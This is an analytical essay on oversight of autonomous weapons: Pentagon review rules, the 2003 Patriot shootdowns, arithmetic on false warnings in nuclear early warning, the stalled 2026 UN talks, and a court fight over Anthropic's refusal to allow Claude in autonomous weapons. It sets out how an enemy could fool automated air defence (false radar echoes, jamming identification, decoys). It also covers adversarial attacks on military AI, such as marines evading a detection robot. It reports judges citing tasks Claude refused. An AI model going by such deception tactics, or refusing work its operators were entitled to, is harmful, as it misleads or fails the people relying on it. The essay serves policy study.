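The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The first two and the under secretary for acquisition must then approve it before the forces use it. At both stages, the officials check the design, testing, training and legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review.

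Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and ships in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming

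These weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable because people can't approve every shot against dozens of incoming missiles, but it covers the kind of system responsible for the best-documented fatal mistakes in this field.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

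Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people. Both shootdowns were errors, and no enemy was deceiving the system.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered Patriot's signal and marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United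 States, so the battery's crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Having a human in the loop didn't help. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

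The following day an American F-16 pilot fired at what turned out to be a Patriot radar, after his instruments warned that a radar had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, describes how a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. Humans were supervising the system, but they apparently didn't realise that their order would make it fire.

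In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable in nine engagements. It also found three weaknesses. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly, as exercises had already shown. Air defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's operating methods were also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few attacks and many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more human control, with changes to the software, displays and training to allow it.

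Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or roughly 4,600 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Two wrongful shootdowns in those missions is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which would look excellent in a laboratory test. But of the 11 targets that Patriot shot at and probably hit, two were friendly, or nearly one in five. Testers who report only accuracy per aircraft could miss how dangerous a system is when real enemies are rare.

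John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, later wrote that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem before the war, but the army had neither fixed it nor prepared crews for it. More testing alone would not have saved the aircraft. The senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 could ask what happened to each fault found in testing, but the directive doesn't require their review for a system like Patriot.

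### What a deceiving enemy could copy

An enemy who wanted to cause similar mistakes could try to recreate the conditions of 2003.

| What went wrong in 2003 | What an enemy could do |
|---|---|
| The software matched an aircraft's path to that of a missile | Transmit false radar echoes that move like a missile, close to friendly aircraft |
| A friendly aircraft did not identify itself | Jam the identification signals |
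| The battery lacked the wider picture | Jam or cut its communications |
| The crew had about a minute | Send cheap decoys together with real missiles |
| The crew trusted the classification | Nothing more, since the training makes the other tricks work better |

An attacker would most likely try to make the battery waste its interceptors, which are expensive and few. Tricking the battery into hitting a friendly aircraft would be much harder, because it would require false echoes in the right place at the right time. Jamming the identification signals needs less precision, because it makes every friendly aircraft in the area look suspicious.

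Tightening the software's criteria so that a Tornado no longer fits them would have helped in 2003, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to disguise a missile by changing its path slightly. A learned classifier might separate missiles from aircraft better than fixed rules do, but it would introduce a vulnerability to adversarial examples. Identification and communications that work under jamming help in both cases.

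Automation bias affects trained people, so telling the crew to be sceptical isn't enough. They need information that doesn't come from the system's classification, such as a link to another radar, and practice with false tracks that instructors have hidden among real ones.

### Tests of military AI under attack

Little is public about how military AI performs against a deliberate attacker. In 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team is to use poisoned data, adversarial patches, model theft and other methods against autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces expect to field within one to three years. DARPA's reason was that researchers had mostly studied such attacks in laboratories,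 and the Pentagon had no established way to assess them on battlefield systems.

That admission came two years after the directive began requiring resistance to adversarial attacks. As of late November 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results. It has good reason for secrecy, since a list of working attacks would help an enemy, but without results outsiders cannot tell whether weapons meet the directive's requirement.

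One of the few public stories comes from an earlier DARPA project, which Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people, using marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about a prototype, and a later model might well recognise a person under a box. Still, the marines needed no knowledge of machine learning to fool the robot, and a human sentry would have spotted them at once.

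### Human control over nuclear weapons

According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024. The statement was a political commitment that did not define control or provide a way to verify it.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law the following month, states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen: through "the functionality of weapons systems", "the validation of communications from command authorities", or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on "the employment of nuclear weapons". The section covers more than the Lima statement because it includes the authenticity of orders,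 and a forged launch order could be as dangerous as an autonomous launch. However, it contains no test that a system has to pass.

Both texts concentrate on the decision and what follows it. Neither expressly covers the information that leads a president to decide. AI could combine satellite and radar data, estimate the chance that an attack is under way and recommend a response, while a human still made the decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that commitment to the earlier stage, although an analyst who passes on a model's conclusion might satisfy it.

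The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows what a well-informed human can contribute. A satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more, he knew the system was new, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the alarm. Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the warning system, and an officer with only a single screen showing "attack, 98% confidence" would have fewer reasons to doubt it.

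Some invented figures show how much depends on separate evidence. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. After an alarm,

odds of a real attack = (0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 0.01,

so the chance is about 1%. If a second system of the same quality also raises the alarm, and the two fail independently, the odds rise by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900. The chance of a real attack is then about 99%.

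Now suppose that the same AI model processes the data from both systems, and that half of the false alarms in one also appear in the other. The second alarm then only about doubles the odds of a real attack (0.99 ÷ 0.5). The chance of a real attack is 2%, but the president sees two systems agree and may believe it is 99%. A human controls the decision throughout, and this arrangement could satisfy both the Lima statement and the American policy.

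An attacker could exploit the use of AI in missile warning systems. A nuclear power has little to gain by faking a missile attack on its rival and more reason to hide a real one, while a terrorist group or a third country might want to provoke a war between two others. Processing satellite and radar data separately, with people who can read the raw signals, would protect against all of these threats as well as ordinary errors. A commitment to keep at least one warning channel free of AI would be more useful than another promise about the final launch decision, and a government could adopt it without waiting for a rival.

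### The UN talks in November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Shortly before the convention's review conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The organisations argued that such weapons could kill unlawfully and make it hard to hold anyone responsible, and that further delay would let them become established.

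About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom. Opponents have long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended early on Saturday 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes a weak mandate to develop, by consensus, an instrument that may not be legally binding. Talks will continue until 2028. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the lack of formal treaty negotiations to Russia. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, nonetheless called the agreement an important achievement. InfoCom adds that some observers and former military officials want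 countries to consider negotiating outside the convention. That would avoid the veto that consensus gives each country, but the countries that make many of the weapons could stay away.

The campaigners list bias and indiscriminate attacks among the dangers, but not deliberate deception of the weapon. A treaty that required human control without requiring the controller to have reliable, independent information would have permitted the Tornado shootdown.

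### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States the argument has moved into the courts. The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic argues that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

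The Pentagon argues that commanders can't depend on a model whose maker has restricted it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited tasks Claude had refused and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training the model, the judges found it reasonable to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

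A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different law was invalid and an unconstitutional act of retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm warns that contractors still face legal risk if they rely on Anthropic's models, because the government needed to win only one of the cases.

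Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to an October report (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before completing the required review, and that punishing a company for its safeguards would discourage others from having any (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. As of late November, the court does not appear to have decided whether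 to rehear it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both worry about an unreliable weapon. Anthropic fears that the model will attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon fears that it won't attack the right one. Either could happen, and neither side appears to have published measurements of how often. It is odd for a private company to settle the matter, since its limits apply only to its own product and it can change them. But the Pentagon's alternative relies on "appropriate" human judgment under a directive that the administration has ordered rewritten.

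The Pentagon also says it doesn't need the disputed use today. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The article also reports that targeting doctrine revised in April envisages AI that starts actions while humans monitor them. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare "may require" completely autonomous systems.

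Other companies have set similar limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how this fits with the June memorandum, which orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress could settle the question by law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

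### When delay costs lives

The main argument for autonomy is speed. A ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second covers 15 kilometres while an operator thinks for ten seconds. Jamming is another reason, because a drone that needs permission to attack cannot do so once the enemy cuts its link. The argument for human control is that a person can notice a mistake before it kills someone, as Petrov did.

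For air defence, the two claims can be compared with a simple calculation. Making the crew check each target saves lives if

m × c × a > n × s × d,

where m is the number of friendly aircraft the software mistakes for enemies, c is the share of these mistakes that the crew catches, and a is the number of people killed per aircraft. On the other side, n is the number of enemy missiles, s is the share that get through because of the delay, and d is the number of people each of those kills. The table uses two mistakes and nine missiles, as in 2003, with 1.5 deaths per aircraft. The other figures are invented.

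| Situation | Lives saved by checking | Extra missiles that get through | Checking saves lives overall if each missile kills fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003: crew catches half the mistakes, delay lets 5% of missiles through | 1.5 | 0.45 | 3.3 people |
| Enemy deception causes 20 mistakes | 15 | 0.45 | 33 people |
| The same, but deception also fools the crew, who catch only 5% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 3.3 people |
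| Massed attack: two mistakes, 100 missiles, delay lets 20% through | 1.5 | 20 | 0.075 people |

Most missiles that get through kill nobody, but in 1991 a single Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. In a massed attack, requiring human approval for each shot would probably lead to more deaths, so the Pentagon is right to allow automatic defence. When there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft, a human check is probably worth the delay. Crews should be able to switch between automatic fire and human approval, and the system has to show clearly which mode it is in, as the loss of the F/A-18 demonstrated.

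In the second row, deception makes human control ten times as valuable, but that gain disappears entirely in the third. If an enemy can fool both the software and the crew with the same signal, the human check adds little except delay.

Nuclear retaliation is different because waiting is usually much less dangerous. A country with missile submarines at sea can absorb an attack and still respond, so its leaders don't have to act on a warning within minutes. The pressure to launch quickly comes mainly from missiles in fixed silos, which an attack could destroy on the ground. A government that wants meaningful human control could plan its forces so that it never has to launch before the first explosion confirms the warning.
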